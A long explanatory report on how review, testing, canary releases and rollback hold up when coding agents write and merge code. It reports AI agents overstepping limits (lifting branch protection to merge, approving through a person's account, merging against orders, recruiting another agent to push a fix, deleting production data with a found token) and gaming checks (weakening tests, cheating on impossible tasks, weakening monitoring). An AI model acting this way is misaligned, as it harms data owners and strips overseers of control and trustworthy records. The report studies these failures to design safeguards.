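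Help Net Security reports that after each new version, Claude Ship's repair agent posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it, and that a developer can tell the agent to stop. These comments help when there are two or three. But after 50 rounds, an engineer who started the work in the evening may find a very different change in the morning and have to review it again from the beginning.

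## Whether a passed check or a recorded approval shows that anyone looked

An approval on GitHub records which account approved which version of the code, and when. A passed check records that a program finished without reporting an error. Companies show both to auditors as evidence that somebody examined a change before release. But an agent can now write the change, write the tests that the check runs, and submit the approval through a person's account.

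### Approvals at Bashi AI

The most detailed account of this problem comes from Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji, the technical lead of a team of three engineers, linked 657 of them to coding agents.

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects customer data. SOC 2 does not require a second person to review each change, but Bashi AI chose to offer such reviews as evidence. Its rule allowed a change into the main branch, the team's shared code, only after someone other than the author approved it and the required check passed.

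Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all using Manji's own GitHub account. One session reviewed the other engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, usually with a script that approved a change if every check on the latest version had passed. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary approval by Manji.

From 3 October, branch protection enforced the rule on everyone. Between then and 16 October, the team merged 263 changes into the main branch, not counting routine updates by a bot, and all of them had a valid approval and a passed check. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. The other 71, or 27%, had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Of these 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped write them, but GitHub's record of them looked like one person checking another's work.

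Manji had made some of these decisions personally and had an agent pass them on, and had left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. As a result, nobody can now find out how many of the 71 approved changes a person looked at, and 43 of those changes had already reached production.

The engineers' own approvals don't prove that they read the code either. One engineer had agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post it. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

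A recorded approval can also leave out a condition that a careful reviewer set. On 16 October the first engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both in full. Both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix.

### Merges that went around the rule

Before 3 October, agents repeatedly changed the protection settings. On 25 September one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its helpers, and restored the rule two hours later. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the number ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during an emergency security repair, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators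 before individual merges and turned it back on afterwards.

Of the 59 changes merged between 28 September and 2 October, 18 had no valid approval at the time. People or agents approved 14 of them afterwards, and nobody approved the other 4. Manji describes nearly all of these as deliberate exceptions, so agents were not defying their instructions in those cases. But the login that let a session approve a change also let it suspend the rule requiring approval.

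The exceptions also removed a safeguard against a second mistake. On 1 October, while enforcement was off, only the merge script was checking test results. After a failed job had run again, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required check on the latest version. It recorded four merges in the company's log as passed, although three had failed the check and the fourth was merged before any run had started. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the four changes may have been harmless.

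Agents had built a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each starting from the code in the one below. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, writing a review for each. On 14 October, an agent session using Manji's account then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, from the top down. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged in a version that the engineer had not approved. The required check on those six versions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and passed.

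These merges did not break the company's rule, because branch protection covered only the main and production branches. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the main branch, GitHub required a new approval and a new passed check. But anyone reading the history would see that the technical lead made seven merges, six of them with outdated approvals.

This is a single case, and Manji, who wrote the paper with Claude's help, also directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. Full enforcement lasted only two weeks, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. Manji had session records from only one computer, so agents may have submitted some of the engineers' approvals too. But the findings are awkward for a company about to be audited, so there was little reason to exaggerate them. The case shows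 that GitHub's records would look the same whether a person or an agent submitted an approval, though it can't show how common agent-submitted approvals are elsewhere.

### Recomputing the rule from the records

Manji checked each merge with an algorithm that uses GitHub's records and does not assume that branch protection worked. It has two conditions:

1. Somebody other than the author approved the change before the merge. The approval names the exact version that merged, and nobody has dismissed it or replaced it with a later review.
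2. The required check ran on that same version. Of the runs that started before the merge, the last one succeeded and also finished before the merge.

Suppose the shop merges its free-shipping repair at 10:30, and version B is the final version of the pull request. The table shows how the algorithm would treat different histories.

| What happened before the 10:30 merge | Result |
|---|---|
| A colleague approved B at 10:10, and the check on B passed at 10:20 | Accepted |
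| A colleague approved version A at 10:00, then an agent added version B, which passed the check at 10:20 | Rejected, because the approval is for an older version |
| A colleague approved B, the check on B failed at 10:20, and a script logged it as passed | Rejected, because the check's own record says it failed |
| A colleague approved B, but the check on B started at 10:40 and then passed | Rejected, because the check came too late |
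| An agent approved B through the colleague's account, and the check passed | Accepted |
| A colleague approved B "once somebody confirms the tax rule", nobody did, and the check passed | Accepted |
| A colleague approved B, and the check passed using only a basket of 60 dollars | Accepted |

The algorithm catches missing, late and outdated evidence. It can't determine who was using an account, what a reviewer wrote, or whether the tests were any good. It also accepts a failure followed by a successful rerun, so a flaky test can let a fault through.

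At Bashi AI, 26% of merges met both conditions before the team began working under the rule, and 41 of 59 did in the week of exceptions. From 3 October, 267 of 273 did, and the other 6 were the lower merges in the stack. Where branch protection is on, every merge should meet the conditions, so the algorithm is mainly useful for finding merges that protection missed. Checking all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a team could run it every night.

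### Checks that pass without testing the change

A test runs code and compares the result with an expected answer. It can pass without checking anything useful if it makes no comparison, uses an input that the fault does not affect, or never runs.

A check can report success without testing anything, as happened in an experiment described in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026). The standing instructions for agents in pyflow, a code-analysis project, named a test folder that the maintainers had since moved. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the outdated command, the test program found no tests. But the agent had passed the output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines, and the system reported that `tail` had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated instruction, the agent's first check of its repair tested nothing.

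The agents usually noticed the false pass from the output and tried again, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. None corrected the instruction, so the next agent would face the same problem. A merge script that checks only whether a command succeeded would not detect the false pass. Counting the completed tests would expose it, and a team can do this for its nightly runs.

More often, the tests run but don't execute the changed lines. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026), half of the 4,387 agent pull requests that changed a program's code included no changes to its tests. In 64.8% of 1,664 merged Python pull requests, the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Unless the agent added a suitable test for those lines, the check would have passed whatever they did.

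In 605 merged Python pull requests where the agent also changed tests, those changes increased the share of new lines tested only 22.5% of the time. Many of the other pull requests added tests that ran different code. Error-handling code was especially poorly tested, with over 80% of its lines untested in both Python and Java. The agents in this dataset are older than today's, so current ones may do better.

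An old test can also stop being useful when the software changes. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a test that removed line breaks before comparing two texts, so it kept passing after a change to the formatting it should have checked. Agents repaired tests that failed but overlooked this one because they had no sign that it was out of date. They stopped once all the tests passed and had run enough of the code.

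### How mutation testing measures a test suite

Mutation testing measures whether tests would notice a fault. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small alteration, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the tests have caught that copy, which is called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught:

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that could be built and run

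Suppose the shop's code gives free shipping when `total >= 50`, and a tool produces four mutants. The table shows what happens as the team adds tests.

| Mutant | Test that $60 ships free | Also test that $50.00 ships free | Also test that $49.99 pays shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` | missed | caught | caught |
| `total >= 51` | missed | caught | caught |
| `total >= 0` | missed | missed | caught |
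| `total < 50` | caught | caught | caught |
| Mutation score | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The first test already runs the only line of code involved, so coverage, the share of lines that tests run, would be 100%. But the mutation score shows that the test would miss three of the four faults, including the shop's original one.

Mutation testing also has limits, because some mutants behave exactly like the original and no test can tell them apart. For example, `total > 49.99` is equivalent to `total >= 50` if the shop counts money in whole cents. More seriously, the score measures whether tests detect changes to the code, not whether the code is correct. Suppose an agent reads the faulty condition `total > 50` and writes a test that expects an order of exactly $50 to be charged for shipping. The test passes on the faulty code and fails on the mutant `total >= 50`, which raises the score even though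 that mutant is the correct program.

### How good agents' tests are

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the tests from 240 open-source projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. All three agents' tests had a higher average mutation score than the human-written originals. The advantage was smaller in larger projects, and in projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines Codex did about as well as people.

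Much of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as people had, but each test covered about 2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test and 11.6 for one by Codex. Pasternak and colleagues also replaced the body of every function with code that does nothing and counted the tests that still passed. Claude Code had the highest average share of such tests. A reviewer who sees hundreds of passing tests may therefore overestimate how much the tests check.

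Other results also favour agents. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared Claude's tests with those of long-established projects such as Django and Pandas, and found that Claude's were not weaker. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), tests that agents added or edited caught 68.1% of mutants in the code the agents had changed, while the earlier tests in the same files caught 45.6%. However, the earlier tests were at a disadvantage because they predated the changes.

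Agents do worse when the faults are subtle and the agents have only a description of what the program should do. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications for 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, versions that each broke a single requirement. Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests caught only 55.5% of the mutants, even though 96.1% of the tests passed on the correct program. When Opus 5 wrote the applications itself from the same specifications, they passed 91.8% of the reference tests.

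In one case, the specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second. Opus 5 had tested two paths and caught the error, but GPT-5.6 Sol had tested only one. Giving an agent the working program as well as the specification did not improve its score, so the agent seems to have understood the requirements but tested too few combinations of inputs.

This benchmark has no human score for comparison. Its reference tests catch every mutant because the researchers selected only mutants that those tests catch. Human test suites can be weak too, and in 50 of Pasternak's C++ projects the original tests caught only 56% of simpler mutants. The result still matters to anyone who relies on a green check, because a suite in which almost every test is correct can miss nearly half of such faults.

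*FeatureArc* (2026) measured more directly what an agent's own passing tests show. It compared attempts at the same stage of the same task, using hidden tests of the requested behaviour. When the agent's own tests were passing at the end of an attempt, its code passed 52.9% of the hidden tests on average, only slightly more than the 47.9% it passed when they were failing. In ordinary projects, the check is more informative because it includes older tests written by other people.

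### Whether agents weaken the checks

Agents can also make a check pass by changing the check. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Leading models often did, and stronger models generally cheated more. This shows what models may do when cheating is the only way to pass, but most real tasks can be passed without it.

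In ordinary work, the evidence is more reassuring. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of coding work by four agents for signs of tampering. It found no case in which an agent marked a test to be skipped, or in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. Such a screen can miss subtler changes. Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 test-writing runs by Codex and found that 11.1% kept a bad expected answer. In some of these, the agent recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but wrote a test that preserved it. In others, it loosened a comparison until the test no longer checked the intended property.

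*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), the largest study comparing agents with people, concludes that its data don't show whether agents weaken existing tests more often than developers do. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. In pull requests involving agents, 0.79% of modified tests lost all their comparisons, against 0.49% in the others. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have been harmless reorganisations that moved a comparison elsewhere. New tests showed the opposite pattern. In pull requests involving agents, 6.4% of them had no comparison of their own, against 10.6% in the others.

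Changing the CI settings can weaken every test at once. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found that the files controlling automated builds and releases made up 3.25% of agents' changes. Builds succeeded about 75% of the time whether or not the agent had changed these files. This suggests that changing them doesn't make builds fail more often, but it doesn't show that the checks remain as strict, because removing a check also helps a build succeed.

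Monitoring can have the same problem. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during routine coding work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Written instructions do little to prevent this. In August a Bashi AI agent merged two pull requests, although its orders were to research a question and take no action. By October the team had written 45 standing corrections for its agents, but technical controls fully enforced only 3 of them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents follow open-source projects' rules. The agents often followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that AI had written the code. But every agent failed to follow rules that banned AI contributions or required a person's approval, wherever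 the researchers placed the rule. Such rules need a control that the agent can't skip, such as a check that blocks the merge.

### An agent that asked another agent for help

Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates production incidents. It could read production logs, write new documents and post in the company's chat channels, but it could not change or release code. After Anthropic upgraded the model, the agent took the initiative to contact a second Claude agent, which could write code, and asked it in Slack to push the fix. The request stopped at a step where a person had to review the change.

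The limits on the first agent's account worked as intended, but they did not cover what it could get other agents to do. The human gate still worked because neither agent could supply the approval. If the second agent had been using an engineer's account, as the agents at Bashi AI did, it might have been able to approve the fix itself. Clinton does not say whether the fix was good, but the gate was equally necessary either way.

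Anthropic now gives each agent an identity with a single purpose and only the permissions it needs. It also logs messages between agents, so investigators can trace a change back to the agent that first asked for it.

### Making an approval mean something

A team should first give agents their own accounts, so that the record at least shows when an agent acted. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also review them, so the team still needs a rule that only a human code owner's approval counts. Agents must not have access to the owners' logins, and it is safest for people to approve from a device or browser session that agents never use.

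Approving every change personally takes time that a small team may not have. Manji's example pull request has 922 changed lines, close to the median for one group of agents' changes. If the 71 changes at Bashi AI were that large, reading them at 400 lines an hour would have taken about 164 hours, or about 16 hours a day over the ten working days. A lead who had to approve them all would have merged far fewer or approved most of them unread.

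The team should therefore also record who decided and what they checked. For the shop's repair, the pricing manager might write: "I tried baskets of $49.99 and $50.00 and confirmed that the threshold is before tax. I did not read the tests." This takes a minute, and a later investigator can learn much more from it than from an approval with no comment. The manager has to submit it personally, because a record that an agent can write doesn't show that a person checked anything. If the manager wants something fixed first, they should request changes, which blocks the merge, instead of approving with a condition.

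Agents should need a person's approval to change branch protection, the CI files or the scripts that decide whether a check has passed, just as they should to change a team's approval policy. The team should also log who made each change and why. Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not include API access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to piece together past settings from the team's notes and the agents' saved sessions. Saving a dated copy of the settings every day would have avoided this.

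The tests should be checked too. A team can run mutation testing on only the lines a change touches, which takes much less computation than running it on the whole program, and show the reviewer any mutants the tests missed.

Most of these remedies are sensible but untested. Bashi AI put one of the eight steps on Manji's checklist in place during the study. It had merge scripts read the required check itself instead of a summary. Three days after the study ended, the company's agents were still using Manji's account.

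## Whether faults can be caught and undone after a change is merged

A team can tolerate weaker checks before a merge if it can find the remaining faults soon afterwards and undo the harm. This depends on how often a fault occurs, whether it affects anything the team measures, and whether restoring the old code also repairs the damage.

### Testing after the merge

Anthropic has focused on automated tests that run after changes merge but before they reach users. Hundreds or thousands of changes can merge while one set of tests is still running, according to *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, a French report on the company's new source control system. An ordinary merge queue doesn't work at that rate because the version it is testing is out of date before the tests finish. @IT reports that Claude repairs conflicts between changes that merged at the same time.

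However, a failed test no longer points to one change. If 1,000 changes were merged between the last good run and a failed one, the team can test the version halfway between them, see which half contains the fault, and repeat. This takes about ten runs, or five hours if each takes 30 minutes and they run one after another. A flaky test can send the search into the wrong half, and other changes may build on the faulty code during the search.

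A person still decides whether to release. They need to see the newest version that passed every test, the changes merged since then, and how many tests ran. They may release despite a failure if it affects only a page that few people use, but they need more information than a mark showing that a test failed to make that choice.

Some companies instead do more testing before the merge. Base Power Company's *Merge, Don’t Queue* describes a team with about 200 pull requests a week that runs its long tests before the merge, while most companies run them afterward or overnight. Danjou, in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, argues that teams should make the check at the merge faster and run it in parallel instead of removing it. He sells merge queues, but his concern has some support. Parallel Coding Agents' *Monorepo tooling* reports that before Uber built its own queue,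 its main branch passed its tests only 52% of the time, because changes that passed separately failed together. Testing before the merge seems the better choice for a team with 200 changes a week, but it may not be practical at 30,000 a day.

Neither arrangement finds faults that the tests don't cover. Anthropic reports that one of its engineers used Claude Code to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into another programming language. The resulting million lines of code passed all of Bun's existing tests before the merge. Nineteen regressions were found afterwards, and the company says it has fixed them all.

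### Feature flags

A program checks a feature flag each time it reaches the new code, and runs the old code if the flag is off. A team can turn the flag on for its own employees, then for 1% of customers, then for everyone.

Anthropic relied on flags during a two-week effort in August to make its website and desktop app faster. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*, Claude found the bottlenecks, wrote the fixes and watched each release. Engineers added nearly 200 flags for risky changes and released the riskiest changes to employees first. The company says none of the 3,000 or more changes caused a rollback or an incident that affected customers.

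There were no incidents in 3,000 changes, so the true incident rate is probably below one in 1,000. But people approved every change, at about 300 per working day, so the result doesn't show that approval is unnecessary. Speed is also easier to check than most business rules because it can be measured. The team counted the instructions the processor carried out, and an automatic test blocked any change that raised the count. Anthropic, which sells the agent that did the work, chose which project to describe.

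A person decides who gets the new behaviour and when, and needs to know which users already have it, what should improve, and what result would justify turning it off. Flags, like muted tests, need an owner and an end date. Ten on-off flags have 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody can test every combination of 200. Anthropic's engineers had removed more than half of theirs by the end of the two weeks. Old flags can be dangerous, as Knight Capital found when it reused one.

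### What a canary release can detect

How long a team has to watch a canary release depends on how many errors the program normally produces.

Suppose a canary gets 10,000 requests an hour, and 0.1% of requests normally fail. That is about 10 errors an hour. The new version has a fault that breaks 1 request in 10,000, so it adds one error an hour. After *t* hours the team expects 10*t* ordinary errors, and chance makes that count vary with a standard deviation of about √(10*t*). The fault has added *t* errors. If the team wants the extra errors to equal three standard deviations before it raises an alarm, then:

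*t* = 3 × √(10*t*), so *t*² = 90*t*, and *t* = 90 hours

After 90 hours the team would expect 900 ordinary errors, with a standard deviation of 30, and the fault would have added 90 more. Even then, there is only about an even chance that the alarm has gone off, because random variation is as likely to lower the count as to raise it. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Requests the fault breaks | Canary requests per hour | Extra errors per hour | Hours to reach three standard deviations | Requests broken by then |
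|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9,000 | 900 |

A fault that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as long to find. A larger canary shortens the search, but the fault still breaks just as many requests before it is found. Few teams would wait 90 hours. At Anthropic's September pace, over 110,000 other changes would merge in that time.

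The calculation also assumes that the normal error rate is known and steady. That rate changes with the time of day, so a careful team compares the canary with an equally large group on the old version. Chance then affects both error counts, which roughly doubles the wait, to 180 hours.

Counting errors by type can shorten the time needed to detect a fault. If the fault affects only the shop's checkout, where errors normally occur once in ten hours, five checkout errors in five hours would stand out. However, each extra measurement can also raise false alarms. A team that makes 13 releases a day and checks 20 measurements for each, with the alarm threshold set at three standard deviations, can expect a false alarm about every three days.

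Software can halt a rollout when a measurement crosses its limit, but a person has to choose the limits beforehand and decide what to do when the result is unclear. Besides the graphs, that person should see how common a fault would have to be for the canary to have detected it so far. A flat graph after one hour is good evidence against a fault that affects 1 request in 100, but almost no evidence against one that affects 1 in 10,000.

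### Comparing the new version with the old one

A team can send copies of the same requests to the old and new versions and compare the answers, rather than wait for errors. If the answers should be identical, any difference suggests a fault. At 10,000 comparisons an hour, the fault that took a canary 90 hours to find has a 95% chance of showing up within three hours.

menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* describes how Anthropic used this method when it rewrote the service that connects customers' programs to its models. Claude produced a first version of the core in about a week, but checking it took months. A language model can answer the same question differently even when the software has no fault, so the team ran the model once and replayed its output through the new version. The comparison then covered only the code that prepares requests and delivers answers.

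In April about 98% of the tests passed, but only about a quarter of the inputs compared on real traffic gave matching results. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have thought the service was nearly finished. The team also found over a hundred places where the tests had become weaker when carried over to the new version. These figures come from Anthropic, and they are more credible because they are unflattering to its product.

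Comparing outputs works less well when a change is supposed to alter them, because somebody has to decide which differences are intended. For the shop's shipping repair, the team could replay last month's baskets through both versions. Only baskets of exactly 50 dollars should give a different result. If an agent had reversed the inequality, nearly every basket would differ, and the mistake would be obvious even though no page crashed. The reviewer needs to see the differences in groups, with an example of each, because 40,000 separate differences are too many to read.

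The copied requests must not charge customers or send emails a second time, so the new version needs a separate database and simulated outside services. In *Submitting Changes*, Cox (2022) describes a system that compares versions statistically on some real traffic, but notes that the system would need control over every release and a lot of configuration. A small team may find it easier to replay a few thousand saved requests by hand before a risky release.

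### Rollback

A rollback puts the previous version back into service. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes how the company depends on fast rollbacks. On a typical working day, Honeycomb makes 12 to 14 releases containing about 70 pull requests in total, or five or six per release, and one to three reverts. Recovery takes less than an hour. Frequent releases limit how long a fault lasts, but a bad release reaches everyone at once, so Honeycomb uses feature flags to limit how many users a fault affects.

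To choose between rolling back, switching off a feature flag and writing a fix, the engineer on call needs to know which release the trouble started with, what else a rollback would remove, and whether the new version has already changed stored data. Honeycomb recommends labelling data from the running program with the pull request and agent session that produced the code. Without such a link, finding the cause can take up most of the time spent on an incident. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes a database query written by AI that worked in the test environment, passed CI and a thorough review, then caused an incident in production. The engineer on call took 28 minutes to find the cause, and Grafana's AI assistant took 8. This was a single incident, and Grafana sells the assistant.

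Rolling back code does not restore lost or altered data, so teams need to prepare separately for changes to stored data. To change how the shop stores prices, for example, a team can add a new price column, fill it while keeping the old one, and delete the old one only after several weeks of correct results. The team also needs backups that it has practised restoring. Second Thoughts expects that Anthropic could recover if its new source control system scrambled data, because the system is built on established storage services. The newsletter adds that the system's design has to provide for such recovery, whether bugs or broken equipment caused the damage.

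### Faults that these methods miss

Canary releases and rollback work well against faults that are frequent, visible and reversible. If checkout fails for one customer in fifty, the error count jumps within minutes, the rollout stops, and the customers try again. Both methods work badly against rare faults and faults that corrupt data. They also miss most security faults, because a security fault doesn't affect any measurement until an attacker exploits it.

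Even common faults can go unnoticed if they don't produce errors. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic affected about 0.8% of requests to one of its models, Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. In the canary example, errors at that rate would add 80 an hour to the usual 10. But the affected users still received answers, some of which were worse. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, and a change in how the company distributed traffic on 29 August spread the first one to many more users. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks missed the problems and that the company identified them only after numerous complaints.

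*Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) summarises the company's explanation for a month of complaints about Claude Code. Three separate product changes caused the problems without taking the service down: a changed default, a caching bug and one line in the model's standing instructions that lowered its score on an internal test by 3%.

The Pragmatic Engineer describes an even plainer fault on the Claude website's opening page. If a paying customer began typing before their subscription details had loaded, the page erased the text about a second later. This happened on every visit, but it would not have registered as a server error. Someone using the page with a paid account would have found it within a minute. This is a good reason to have someone try each release as a customer would, even after it passes automatic checks.

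Anthropic supplements ordinary alerts with Claude agents that monitor the health of individual parts of its source control system by reading logs and measurements. According to @IT, the agents notice subtle problems that people used to overlook. This may help catch faults that cause odd patterns in the logs, but not faults that leave no trace there.

### What happened at companies that merged more

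The most useful figures on incidents come from Honeycomb, where incidents rose roughly in line with merges. The company had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 it merged about 2.5 times as many changes as before and had 32 incidents, 1.7 times the 2024 level, so there were fewer incidents per change. In the second quarter it merged changes at about the same rate but had 53 incidents, 2.9 times the 2024 level.

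Honeycomb reports no dramatic failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database or corrupted customer data, and credits flags, limited access rights and barriers between parts of its system. People approve every change. But 53 incidents a quarter is about four a week, up from one or two, and Honeycomb acknowledges that this has strained the teams that handle them. Even if each incident is small, people have less time to investigate its cause. Honeycomb sells monitoring tools, so it benefits if readers decide they need more monitoring, but a company in that business is also unlikely to want to publicize a rise in its own incidents.

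Other companies report better results. At Salesforce, merged pull requests per developer rose 79% in a year while incidents fell 5%, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per merged change fell by almost half. Salesforce sells AI agents and has not had the figures checked independently. Mergify, Danjou's company, found that AI-assisted pull requests broke the main branch about half as often as others. Breakage was also far more common in large teams and in private code, so part of the difference could come from where people use AI.

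The broadest evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals every year. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, a measure of how often releases fail and need repair. It also linked AI to slightly slower delivery. The 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 respondents, linked AI adoption to faster delivery but still to lower stability. These are associations between survey answers, and teams under pressure to ship may both use more AI and break more things. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate the fall in stability.

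Teams that merge more changes with AI should expect more incidents unless they also improve how they release. The evidence from DORA and Honeycomb supports this and outweighs Salesforce's single comparison. Revert rates can stay flat even as incidents rise, because a team can repair a fault without reverting the change.

### CrowdStrike, PocketOS and Amazon

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes disrupted flights, hospitals and banks around the world. No coding agent was involved. The update was a small data file that told CrowdStrike's program which suspicious behaviour to look for. According to the company's own analysis, the file used 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have touched, which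 crashed Windows. An automatic validator had approved the file because of a bug in the validator.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, but sent data files like this one to everybody at once. A canary release would have stopped the faulty file, because the fault was so frequent and obvious that a few hundred computers would have revealed it within minutes. Rollback was much less useful. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, and people had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files too.

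In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data. The deletion took seconds and also erased the volume's backups, which Railway kept in the same place. The newest separate backup was about three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

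The agent acted directly on the live system and never submitted a code change, so no test, flag or canary would have helped. A token that could not delete anything, or a rule that a person must confirm any deletion of production data, would have stopped the agent. A delay before deletions become final, or a recent backup in a separate account, would have made the mistake easy to undo.

Amazon's case is less clear because the company and the press disagree about the causes. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS service had been interrupted for about 13 hours the previous December after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, since an engineer had broader access than intended. On either account, narrower access or a second person's approval of the deletion would probably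 have prevented the interruption.

In March the newspaper reported that Amazon's retail business had called its engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors, and junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed the report. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal page.

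A senior engineer's sign-off would have stopped that mistake only if the engineer knew the page was out of date, or if the tool had shown where its advice came from. A staged release with an automatic halt would be better protection against an outage like the one that kept many customers from shopping on 5 March, which Amazon attributed to a software deployment. Failed orders are frequent and easy to count, and the halt would work whether a person or an agent had written the change, and however busy the senior engineer was.
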